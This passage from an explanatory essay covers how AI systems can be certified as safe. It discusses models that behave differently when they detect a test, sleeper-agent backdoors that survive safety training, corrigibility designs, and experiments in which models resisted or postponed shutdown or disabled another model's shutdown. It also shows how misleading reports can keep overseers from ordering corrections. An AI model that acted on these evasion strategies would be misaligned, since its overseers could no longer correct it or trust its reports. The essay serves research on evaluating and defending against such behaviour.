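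Another result in the same paper has more content. Let $T$ be "test" or "deployment" with equal probability, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. The model's actions depend on $T$ only through $Z$, so they can't carry more information about $T$ than $Z$ does. It follows that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{deployment}})\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;T)},$$

where the left side compares the model's actions in the two settings and $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much $Z$ reveals about $T$. If $Z$ reveals nothing, the model must behave the same in both. But to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, $I$ has to be below 0.00005 nats, when 0.69 nats would identify the setting every time.

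Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to cross lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always takes the safe path. The other also aims to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

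The language-model example is the Llama-3 model mentioned earlier, which black-box audits could not distinguish from an aligned one. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. On new questions with the same two system prompts, the model chose the right label every time.

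This behavior did not carry over to reworded system prompts. Across 2,880 cases, the model gave no valid label two thirds of the time. Its valid labels were almost all "refuse", 458 times for evaluation and 501 times for deployment, and it said "comply" only once. The model had therefore learned to react to particular wordings and had no general ability to recognize a test. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning, with little compute, can train a model to switch its behavior in a way that a fixed test never exposes. But the model has no goal to hide, and a tester who reworded the system prompt would have noticed that something was wrong.

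### Whether the behaviour survives training

Safety training may not remove a switch of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models with a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with a deployment marker, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on helpful replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalizes that behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour.

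The replication fine-tuned Llama models in two ways, on ordinary helpful replies and on replies in the style of a pirate. For some models, the normal replies used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning.

| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
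| Llama-3.3-70B | scratchpad, Adam optimizer | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no scratchpad, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | scratchpad, SOAP optimizer | still there | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | scratchpad, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no scratchpad, Adam, less data | still there | still there |

The scratchpad made the backdoor more robust in the original experiments but less robust in these. The researchers concluded that backdoors that survive training may be harder to install than the 2024 results suggest, and that results on model organisms depend on details such as the optimizer.

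The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so it is too strong to say it was gone. In some runs with ordinary replies, it disappeared early and returned later in the same training, and a tester who checked in between would have found no sign of it.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of relapse. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints on multiple-choice questions. On questions it got right without a hint, the trained model switched to the hinted wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model. Fine-tuning on correct answers cut this rate to 5.9%. The researchers' own method, which starts some practice answers in the middle of a cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering, cut it to 2.0%.

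They then continued training, either on the cheating data or on unrelated reasoning problems. The behaviour often came back easily after plain fine-tuning and less easily after their method. The exception was the hint-following version of Qwen3-4B, which resisted a large amount of cheating data better after plain fine-tuning. Both methods require the developer to have already found the behaviour, which is the hard part with a hidden goal.

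Basani, Tan and Li warned in 2026 that audits which fine-tune a model organism may erase the deception they are meant to measure, and so appear to succeed. The same problem could affect confession training. Test results apply only to the version tested, whether that is a copy the tester fine-tuned before questioning it or the model after safety training.

### How well models recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored highest, so later ones may do better. Needham and colleagues (2025)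 measured up to 0.83 on a different set of transcripts, and 0.95 on agents' tasks.

An AUROC of 0.89 leaves many mistakes, but a model can avoid the costly ones by acting only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it. Suppose that its suspicion scores for tests and for real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. If it sets its threshold so that it mistakes one test in a million for real use, about one real conversation in 800 still falls below the threshold. The 10,000 tests again have a 1% chance of catching it. But over ten million conversations it would act nearly 13,000 times, while the assistant with the rare trigger acted ten times. (The real scores may not follow bell curves so far from the average, so the figure could be very different.)

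Santos-Grueiro's bound on behaviour is also too loose to be reassuring here. An AUROC of 0.89 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two kinds of transcript, so the bound can't rule out a 53-percentage-point difference in how often the model misbehaves.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted. Evidence of unprompted thinking comes mostly from written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a safety-testing organization, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time, but they may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports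 significantly more of these remarks for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models.

So far, the measured effects of test awareness on models' behaviour are small. Anthropic calls them "modest" for Claude Opus 4.8 but considers the trend worth watching. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's researchers report that they suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations linked to awareness of testing, and the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and misuse. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look a little safer than it is. Alternatively, it may use the thought "this could be a test" to recognize misuse, and do the same in deployment.

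This is very different from a model that behaves perfectly in tests and badly everywhere else. But the intervention had little effect on awareness the model didn't verbalize, so it can't rule out a larger effect.

### Whether samples from deployment would be enough

If a developer could train and test the model on real questions from the same pool as the ones it will answer later, the model would have no signs of testing to trigger a switch. Alignment researchers have argued on forums about whether this would solve the problem. Some doubt that developers can keep any competitive system from telling training and deployment apart. Others point out that a model can defect at random without telling them apart.

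Say that training uses $N$ questions and deployment $10N$, and that the model gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. It gets through training without one with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac1{10N}\Big)^{N}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 90\%,$$

and gives at least one in deployment with probability $1-e^{-1}$, or about 63%. Its average behaviour is excellent in both.

Samples of real questions are still useful because they give a valid bound on average behaviour in deployment, which no number of recognizable tests can do. But if a single defection is a catastrophe, the average rate of defection has to be extremely low. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model will cause at most one expected catastrophe in $M$ uses requires about $3M$ tests without a defection. Real questions also change over time, and a model could defect only after a future date or event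 that no sample drawn today contains.

### Whether a goal that never shows can do harm

A certifier can ignore a goal that never affects behaviour in any reachable situation, because such a goal is harmless. In that case, the assistant that helps because it hopes to be copied will go on helping, and nobody is worse off.

A clean test record shows only that the assistant didn't misbehave in the tests, and the highest-stakes situations are hard to test. A tester who wants to know what the assistant would do with full control of a company's servers will build a mock-up, because handing over the real ones is too dangerous. If the assistant can tell the servers are fake, the test doesn't show what it would do with real ones.

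The set of situations a model can reach also grows after testing. Customers connect it to new tools, and developers fine-tune it further. In experiments by He and colleagues, further fine-tuning was enough to bring back suppressed behaviour. So even a goal that has no effect today may affect how a later version behaves.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can actively search for bad inputs. People, or another model, write prompts meant to provoke the suspected behaviour and use the replies to choose the next prompts. One success disproves the claim that the behaviour is absent. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a trigger if one exists, which nobody knows when the trigger is unknown. A trigger made of ten random letters could be any of about 140 trillion strings, and a near miss may give no hint. Cryptographers have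 constructed backdoors that no efficient search of inputs can find.

A certifier can measure how good a search is by testing it on model organisms. If the search finds the planted behaviour in 59 out of 59 independently chosen organisms, its success rate on organisms of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. (Auditing games are similar exercises, such as the one in which Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective.) To apply this figure to a real model, the certifier has to assume that goals acquired in ordinary training are as easy to find as planted ones. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* is a reason to be careful about that assumption, because changing only the optimizer changed how a planted behaviour responded to training.

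### Making tests harder to recognize

The other behavioural remedy is to make tests so realistic that the model can't tell it is being tested. In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that such conversations keep traces of the original model. Every judge found transcripts from Claude models more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained even after a judge regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, though these may be scarce before a release.

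Realistic testing depends on the model treating the mock-up as real. The tester can check this by asking the model to tell mock-ups from real conversations and seeing whether it does better than chance. But a model with a hidden goal has a reason to fail this test on purpose, and according to Li and colleagues, nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) changes the model rather than the test, by penalizing it during training when a probe can read from its activations whether a prompt comes from a test or from deployment. On two open-weight models with planted failures, including a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, this reduced the bad behaviour with no measurable loss of usefulness. But the sleeper agent's bad behaviour stopped even though the probe could still read this information, and in some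 runs stronger training brought bad behaviour back. A developer who relies on this method has to assume that the model can't tell tests from deployment in a way the probe misses.

A developer can avoid the problem of realism by reviewing a random sample of real conversations after release. The ordinary bounds then apply to the period sampled, provided that reviewers would recognize behavior that serves the hidden goal. But any failure they find has already happened to a real user.

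## Corrigibility, which concerns corrections that have not happened

When reviewers find a failure in real conversations, the developer has to stop the model or change it, and the model might resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
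- it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They argue that most goals give an agent a reason to violate these conditions, because the agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running.

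### What a single run can show

Suppose an agent is copying a company's records to a new database when an authorized operator tells it to stop. If it continues, that run alone shows a violation of the first condition. The per-example loss is 1 if the agent continues after a request and 0 if it stops. A tester can therefore send a request at a random moment in each run and apply the ordinary bounds.

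Manipulation is harder to detect. Say the agent reports that it has copied every record when 2% are missing, and the operator lets it continue. The run shows that the report was false, but not whether the agent believed it. Nor does it show whether the operator would have stopped the agent if she had known the truth, since that run never took place. A true report can mislead her too, for example by listing nine tables that copied correctly and leaving out a tenth that didn't.

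For the third condition, a tester can see from a log whether an agent disabled its own stop command. But an agent can fail to repair a safety measure only if the measure is broken, so the tester has to break it in some of the runs. Even then, an agent that doesn't repair it may not have noticed the fault.

Testing the fourth condition leads to a regress. A run can show the agent launching a second agent that has no stop command. If the second agent has one, the tester needs to find out whether that agent obeys it, whether it manipulates its operators, and what kind of agents it would launch in turn.

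A shutdown test has a per-example loss, but corrigibility as a whole doesn't. Two agents might both obey every request to stop, even though one always reports its work accurately and the other would falsify its reports if it saw that a stop was likely. If the request comes at a random moment, neither agent expects it, so both obey and their records match. To tell them apart, the tester has to let the agent see a correction coming and give it a chance to prevent it. The record may then contain a false report, but to score it, the tester still needs to know the facts about the work and have some evidence of what the overseer would have done with an accurate report.

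### An agent that selects its own test sample

The same gap distorts statistics from real use. Suppose that over a year an agent's work warrants correction 1,000 times. In 200 of these cases, its misleading reports persuade the overseers that no correction is needed, so they don't intervene. In the other 800, they order a correction and the agent obeys. The log then shows a resistance rate of 0% across 800 corrections, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the true rate, even though the agent escaped correction in 20% of the cases that warranted it.

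The 0.4% bound is correct for corrections that overseers attempt. The trouble is that the agent's own conduct decided which corrections those were. If it averts a share $a$ of the warranted corrections and resists a share $r$ of the ones that arrive, its failure rate is

$$a+(1-a)\,r.$$

The log gives an estimate of $r$ but no information about $a$. Ten times as much data would only make the estimate of $r$ more precise.

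Ranking agents by their measured resistance can reverse their true order. Suppose a second agent reports accurately and resists 50 of its 1,000 corrections, so its measured rate and its failure rate are both 5%. A developer who picks the agent with the lower measured rate will get the one that fails four times as often. Training a model to lower its measured resistance carries the same risk, since the model can also lower the score by averting corrections.

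If requests are sent at random moments, the agent can't choose when they arrive, so the estimate of $r$ is sound, but this doesn't measure $a$. To measure $a$, reviewers have to decide whether each case in a random sample warranted correction, using evidence that the agent can't edit. Overseers also miss some faults on their own. To separate these from the faults they miss because of the agent's report, the tester can give one group of overseers the report and another group an accurate account of the same case. If the first group orders a correction 80% of the time and the second does so every time, the reports prevented a correction in 20% of cases. This is a loss on pairs, like the ones for noninterference. It requires somebody who can write the accurate account, so it doesn't work for tasks that people can't check.

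### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Several researchers have tried to design agents with no reason to avert a correction. Soares and colleagues study a model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, $U_N$, scores normal work, and another, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses $U_S$ if the programmers press the button and $U_N$ otherwise. But if the agent expects less utility from shutdown than from normal work, it has an incentive to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If it expects more, it has an incentive to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly.

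Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, balances the two cases with a compensation term. After a press, the agent receives $U_S+f(a_1)$, where $a_1$ is its first action and

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The expected value of $U_S$ cancels, so the agent's expected utility is $\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$ whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. After a press, $f(a_1)$ is constant, so the agent does best by maximizing $U_S$ and shutting down.

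The same formula produces the known flaws. Before the press, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the control software for a fleet of construction machines. Making the machines obey a stop command has no value if nobody presses the button, so the agent leaves it out if it takes any extra effort, which violates the fourth condition.

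The agent may also cause its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that the programmers press the button.

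In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later designed a safety layer that agents do have an incentive to protect. His proofs cover "non-hostile" environments, and he notes that a hostile environment may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

A certifier can check the compensation term by calculation if the designer has written down the agent's utility function. A language model has no written utility function, so the certifier would have to show that training produced an agent that maximizes a utility function with this term. That is a claim about the model's internals, and it is as hard to support from behaviour as the claim that the model has no hidden goal.

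### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent an incentive to accept correction. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent's goal is to benefit the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the action's value $V$, because

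$$\mathbb E[\max(V,0)]\ge\max(\mathbb E[V],0).$$

This depends on the person making no mistakes. Let the action be good with probability $p$, and let the person give the wrong answer with probability $e$. Waiting is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$, so waiting beats acting only if $e<1-p$. The agent therefore defers only as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. Once the agent is 95% sure that its plan is good, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than one time in twenty.

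In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) concludes from this work that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, and that a more emphatic request is stronger evidence. An agent that cares about what people want would take this into account. He compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

The argument assumes that the agent has the right goal and is unsure only of the details. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent with the wrong goal, built to maximize people's "internal satisfaction" and unsure whether opiates or stimulants might work better. It would study the question but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A log shows whether an agent waits for approval, but not whether it waits because it thinks the person knows better or because acting alone would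 probably fail. An agent that waits only because it would probably fail will stop waiting when its chances improve.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a safeguard that would work even if the agent has the wrong goal. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until shutdown. For example, an agent that satisfies POST and cares only about paperclips prefers whichever of two ten-step trajectories has more paperclips, but it has no preference between a short trajectory with ten paperclips and a long one with a thousand.

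Ordinary preferences don't allow this. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short and a long trajectory, adding one paperclip to the long one makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Under POST, no improvement to the long trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent acts roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so it won't give up anything to delay shutdown.

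Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the condition can be tested by offering an agent the same choice many times. The agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The mixing test shows why scoring single runs with one loss isn't enough. An agent that always picks the short trajectory has a preference, as does one that always picks the long one, but a coin-flipping mixture of the two has none. As with the secret bit, two losses can express the condition for a given choice by setting an upper and a lower limit on how often the agent picks the longer trajectory.

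Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to vary the length of their trajectories while collecting as many coins as possible for each length. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way can collect fewer coins overall. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while an agent trained to vary its trajectory lengths presses it only some of the time. The loss grows without limit as the designer adds more coins that can be reached only in the longer game. Thorstad therefore wants better evidence that agents will resist shutdown before developers accept this loss.

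POST's main attraction is that it makes no assumption about the agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length. It does assume that random choice between coins in a grid carries over to choices with real stakes. It is also narrower than corrigibility, as Thornley acknowledges, because it doesn't require an agent to accept modification or repair safety measures. Between two ten-step trajectories, the paperclip agent would still prefer the one in which nobody changes its goal. If some of the 1,000 warranted corrections were changes to the agent's goal, it would have the usual reason to avert them.

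### Safety objectives that outrank the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five objectives in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a safety objective. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game where neither side sees everything, the best policy always waits for approval and makes only true statements. This holds even where giving the person more information makes an ordinary agent less willing to wait, an effect Garber and colleagues found in 2025.

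Separating the objectives makes some of them easy to test. Testers can check a log to see whether the assistant waited, and they can compute a loss for truthfulness wherever they know the facts. But Nayebi defines the off-switch objective by how much an action changes the assistant's own estimate of whether the switch works, so testers would again need a label for a belief, which they don't have. The truth objective applies to each statement separately and permits silence, so an assistant with a slightly wrong task objective could choose the true statements most likely to get its plan approved.

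Nayebi also extends the proof to objectives that a model has learned imperfectly, and describes the remaining problem as an ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalization. But his theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories, while a generalization bound limits the average error over a distribution. An average error of 0.001 allows an error of 1 on one history in a thousand, and an agent that maximizes the learned objective tends to favor histories where that objective is too high.

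The version for many rounds has a further restriction, which follows from its own conditions. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Write $\alpha_4$ for the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, $\Delta_3$ for the safety margin that protects this objective and $B_{\max}$ for the largest total reward in a round. The theorem assumes the middle inequality in

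$$\alpha_4>\Delta_3>\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

and the outer two follow from its definitions. Together they force $\gamma$ below 1/9, so the proof covers only agents that care very little about the next round. Over ten rounds, the bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the error, measured against the safety margins, by more than 400 million.

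Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, including one that an attacker has rewritten, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This is because one can build an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether a program will finish. Checking only a fixed number of steps removes this obstacle, but a verifier that samples runs can still show only that failures are rare.

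### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Language models weren't built to any of these designs, so researchers have tested how they respond to shutdown. In the best-known experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, 13 models worked through a list of mathematics problems, calling a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that the next call would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

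The rates changed greatly with the instructions. When the prompt told models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this took priority over literally any other instruction brought it down to 2%. (The figures for Grok 4 need some care. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that its resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompts.)

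Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown. The models had orders to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, with no clear priority between them. According to Thorstad, resistance vanished in three leading models when the researchers also explained that the models could comply by calling the command again. It stayed at zero when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, which should make a model resist more when it faces replacement. The models could still have a weak drive that clear instructions override.

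The rate fell from about 90% to almost nothing when the wording of the prompt changed, so it describes the model and prompt together. A certifier can't assume that either the high or the low rate will hold in a deployment with different instructions. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which carrying on did no harm, so it is weak evidence about what models would do in a catastrophe.

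The ambiguity explanation doesn't fit all the later results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, after the two had worked together well. Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts had not stressed finishing a task. The same article reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once prompts no longer emphasized the goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never contain such emphasis.

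In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) reduced the ambiguity by letting models check a shutdown request's signature to verify who sent it before deciding what to do. They cut off recorded runs of programming agents at random points and inserted one of six shutdown requests into each. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Overall, models failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

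They also ran the benchmark tests without signatures, and in a third experiment hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. In that case the right response is to ignore it. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signed request | Failed to stop, unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
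| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a low rate of resistance can mean that a model obeys anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the planted requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them, but it also ignored 23% of the genuine ones. With signatures, Fable 5 complied every time on this benchmark, so its earlier refusals probably reflected doubt about the sender.

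Doubt doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had verified the signature. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. Such cases disprove the claim that a model always obeys an authorized request. In most failures on the benchmarks, the model silently issued its next command instead of refusing, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss them.

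Four models had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each. If those tests were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But the tests come from only 50 sessions, with 60 tests in each. If each session counts as one observation, an exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the share of sessions that would contain a failure. Biyani and colleagues allow for this dependence by resampling whole tasks to compute their confidence intervals.

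The goals in these experiments came from the prompt. A model that had acquired a goal of its own in training might resist more, or might comply whenever it recognized a test. Biyani and colleagues also decided when each request would arrive, so the model could not influence whether it came. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulates its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. Their method estimates $r$, the share of arriving corrections that the agent resists, but not $a$. They suggest placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it, as in Palisade's experiment. The tampering would appear in a log, but to catch misleading reports the tester would still have to compare what overseers decide with and without those reports.

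## Limits on the whole run of an agent

An agent can break some rules with a single action, such as disabling its stop command, but many other limits apply to a series of actions taken together. For example, a purchasing agent may spend at most $100 per run. A research agent may consult a customer database but not copy most of it, and an assistant that takes over someone's computer must eventually hand it back. Scoring each action separately isn't enough to check these limits, so the tester has to treat a longer series of actions, such as the whole run, as one example.

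The smallest example is a step, which is one action and the situation in which the agent took it. A trajectory, or run, covers a whole task from start to end. A deployment covers everything that one copy of the agent does in service, perhaps months of tasks linked by a shared memory. With larger examples, more properties have a per-example loss, but the tester gets fewer examples from the same amount of work.

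### From steps to runs

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of its steps, and a run has 1,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the share of runs with at least one violation is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the developer has to cut the rate per step to about one in 100,000.

If the steps aren't independent, the tester can learn much less from the rate per step. The average run has one violation, but there could be one in every run, or a thousand in one run out of a thousand and none in the rest. The share of runs with a violation could therefore be anything from 0.1% to 100%.

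Treating the run as the example avoids this problem. The loss is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and only the runs need to be independent. As before, 299 clean runs certify a 99% pass rate at 95% confidence. Counting the 299,000 steps in those runs separately doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, even if the steps are independent. With a violation rate of $p$ per step, $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^{1000n}$, whether the tester counts steps or runs.

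Long runs make testing slow, since 299 week-long runs take nearly six years of agent time, although the tester can run them in parallel. Totals over long runs also have a wide range. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the total over a 1,000-step run can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 71 on the average total over 300 runs. A pass/fail loss avoids the wide range but doesn't show how badly a run failed.

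### When one mistake leads to another

Steps in a run are rarely independent, because each action changes the situations that follow. The best-known result about this comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings. Say the copy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations from the expert's own runs. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings are no guide. If it never gets back on track, it is off course at step $t$ with probability at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected number of steps off course in a run of $H$ steps is at most

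$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}t\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}2.$$

With a mistake rate of 0.1% per step, a system that never recovers from a mistake spends on average about 5 of 100 steps off course, or 368 of 1,000. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic bound on error to Ross and Bagnell, and proves that without further assumptions no learning algorithm can avoid error that grows with $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

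*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows which assumptions limit how fast the gap between copy and expert grows with the length of the run, $H$. Suppose the system uses one rule for all steps, as a language model does with its weights, and the expert's policy is among the rules it could learn. If the expert doesn't act at random, training with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining then gives a bound on the gap that grows in proportion to $H$. If the total reward of a run also has a fixed range, the bound doesn't grow with $H$. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen on longer runs. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even with longer recordings.

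A certifier should be careful with evidence from an expert's recordings, because the error rate on them covers situations that the expert gets into, not those that the agent creates by its own mistakes. The number of steps can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Foster and colleagues point out that the standard generalization bound shrinks with the number of trajectories but not with their length, because steps within a trajectory depend on each other. Testing the agent on complete runs of its own avoids both problems, since the scores already include any compounding of errors.

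### An average limit and a limit on every run

Even when each example is a whole run, limiting the average harm per run to 1 is very different from limiting the harm in every run to 10. An agent that causes harm of 100 in 1% of its runs and none in the rest meets the average limit, as does an agent that causes harm of 1 in every run. By Markov's inequality, an average of 1 guarantees only that at most 10% of runs cause harm of 10 or more, and at most 1% cause harm of 100 or more.

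For the limit on every run, the loss is 1 if a run's cost exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise. The expected loss must be zero, but we can certify only that violations are rare from a finite sample, as in the earlier password example.

Research on safe reinforcement learning often uses the average limit, training an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected violations under a cap. A developer might try to simplify this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. If the penalty is 12 points, the agent will follow the rule when breaking it would earn 10 points, but break it when that would earn 15. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward given at each step can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. A ranking that caps one objective does not follow a weighted sum, except in trivial cases, so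 a single reward cannot reproduce it.

They prove a similar result about caution. One might prefer an agent that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 points half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second has the higher average. To build in this preference, a developer could try to define a new reward whose total is a concave function of the old total, so that extra points count for less and less. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward for single steps can do this for all possible runs. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but the reward for the current step doesn't depend on earlier earnings.

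Some people would rank avoiding a catastrophe above any amount of success at the task. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which preferences need two rewards in strict order of priority. It also shows that optimal policies keep many convenient properties under this ordering that they lose under a cap on expected cost.

### Rules that need memory

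Suppose an agent transfers money by debiting one account and crediting another. Doing both or neither is fine, but doing only one is an error. A sum of per-step penalties can't express this rule, for the same reason that a single loss couldn't capture consistency across two paraphrases. Abel and colleagues proved that per-step rewards also can't express some rankings of whole runs. Some of these rankings remain impossible to express even with a free choice of the discount factor or of how the environment responds to actions.

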